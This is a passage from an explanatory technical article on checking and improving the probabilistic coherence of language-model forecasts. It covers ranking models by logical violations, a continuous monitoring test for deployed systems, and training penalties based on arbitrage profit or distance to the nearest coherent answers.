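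The assumed logical relations between questions deserve more care than the choice of solver, especially if the insurer plans to correct the forecasts. Kotawala replaced the combined answers with the nearest coherent ones and compared both with what happened. The Brier score improved for negation, "and" questions and partitions, as expected from the theorem about nearest coherent forecasts. For "or" questions it got slightly worse, by 0.0027, which could be chance, but Kotawala attributes the change to a few questions whose recorded outcomes contradicted the assumed relation. The theorem guarantees an improvement only if the outcome is one of the listed atoms.

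### Ranking models

A fair ranking requires the same panel, prompt and scoring for every model. An exact check on a small constructed panel suits this well because the tester knows the logic and the result doesn't depend on which rule someone chose to test. Andrews and Sarkar needed only 1,400 queries per model to separate nearly all pairs of models. They calculated the profit for each run before averaging, so they could compare one model's five runs with another's single run. Averaging the answers first would have given the model with five runs an advantage.

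The ranking can depend on how violations are scored. When Qwen3.8-27B stated its probabilities, its average gap on the negation check was about twice Jev's. But Li and colleagues also counted gaps larger than 0.1, and Qwen's rate was lower, at 11.9 percent against Jev's 19.0 percent. Qwen's violations were rarer but larger, so it would rank ahead by failure rate, but someone concerned about occasional serious contradictions would prefer Jev.

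Bounded checks still help explain the ranking. Li and colleagues used them to find that most of Jev's incoherence came from assigning too much probability to statements that a single label applies. Tests of one identity can also be cheap. Potash's test of the law of total probability cost between $1 and $70 per model.

If two prompts produce different rankings, the tester should report both. If a model stops being coherent when a user mentions something unrelated, such as coffee, its score under the standard prompt overstates how useful it is.

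### Monitoring a system in use

Users ask questions in no particular order, and nobody supplies the logical relations among them, but an operator can still run bounded checks where the relations are obvious. In one of Kotawala's examples, a system asked four specialist models about the largest American AI startup to go public in 2026. Each estimated the probability that the company would come from one sector, without being told that the sectors covered every possibility. Their answers added up to 2.50. Adding four numbers takes almost no computation, and moving them to the nearest coherent set took about a millisecond with no further model calls.

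Kotawala also proposes a test that an operator can watch continuously. Checking an ordinary 5 percent test again every day would eventually produce a false alarm. Kotawala's test instead keeps a score that starts at 1 and changes with each new set of answers:

$$E_t=\prod_{s=1}^{t}\exp\left[\lambda\left(\varepsilon_s^2-\frac{m_s}{4K_s}\right)-\frac{\lambda^2 m_s}{2K_s}\right].$$

Here $\varepsilon_s$ is the Euclidean distance from the answers in round s to the nearest coherent set of answers. Round s has $m_s$ questions, each run $K_s$ times, and λ is a positive number the operator chooses beforehand. The term $m_s/(4K_s)$ allows for noise, since the frequency of "yes" over $K_s$ runs has a variance of at most $1/(4K_s)$. If the system is coherent, the score doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5 percent.

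This guarantee makes the method less sensitive. With four questions and eight runs of each, the noise allowance is 0.125, so the score can grow only when the distance exceeds about 0.35. The average distance for partitions in Kotawala's main experiment was 0.118. If the distance stayed at that value, a set of four questions would need at least 72 runs per question for the score to grow at all. The startup example had a distance of 0.749. Even if every round had that distance, the score would take 16 rounds to reach 20 with the best choice of λ.

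Stated probabilities usually vary less, so an operator who has measured their noise could use a smaller allowance, but the guarantee would then depend on that measurement. The operator could also check a random sample of tuples each week and track the failure rate. This takes more model calls, but it detects small changes better and covers questions that no user asked together.

### Training a model to be coherent

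Andrews proposes using the arbitrage profit as a training penalty. It requires no outcome data, and for a panel like the 14 stock-return events, calculating it takes 14 answers and a tiny linear program. Andrews and Sarkar suggest that this exact score for a whole set of answers may be less noisy than one from a learned reward model, but they didn't train a model this way.

Their proposal addresses a weakness of training on a few bounded checks. When Paleka and colleagues repaired forecasts using one or two rules, violations of other rules sometimes grew. An exact penalty includes every rule that applies to the panel, so the model can't reduce it to zero by satisfying one rule and breaking another. Drawing new panels at random would also make it harder for the model to learn a fix that works only on questions it has already seen.

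One drawback of arbitrage profit as a training signal is that a small change in an answer affects the profit only if the bettor has a stake in that event. In the earlier stock example, the bettor used three of the 14 events, so training on the profit would push only those three answers towards coherence, even if the other eleven contained smaller contradictions. Training on the squared distance to the nearest coherent set would push every answer that differs from its value in that set. Computing this distance requires a quadratic program instead of a linear one, which is still easy to solve for a panel of this size.

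Neither penalty rewards accuracy, so Andrews recommends using coherence alongside other training signals. The small models trained on Dutch books alone, for example, drifted to uninformative answers.
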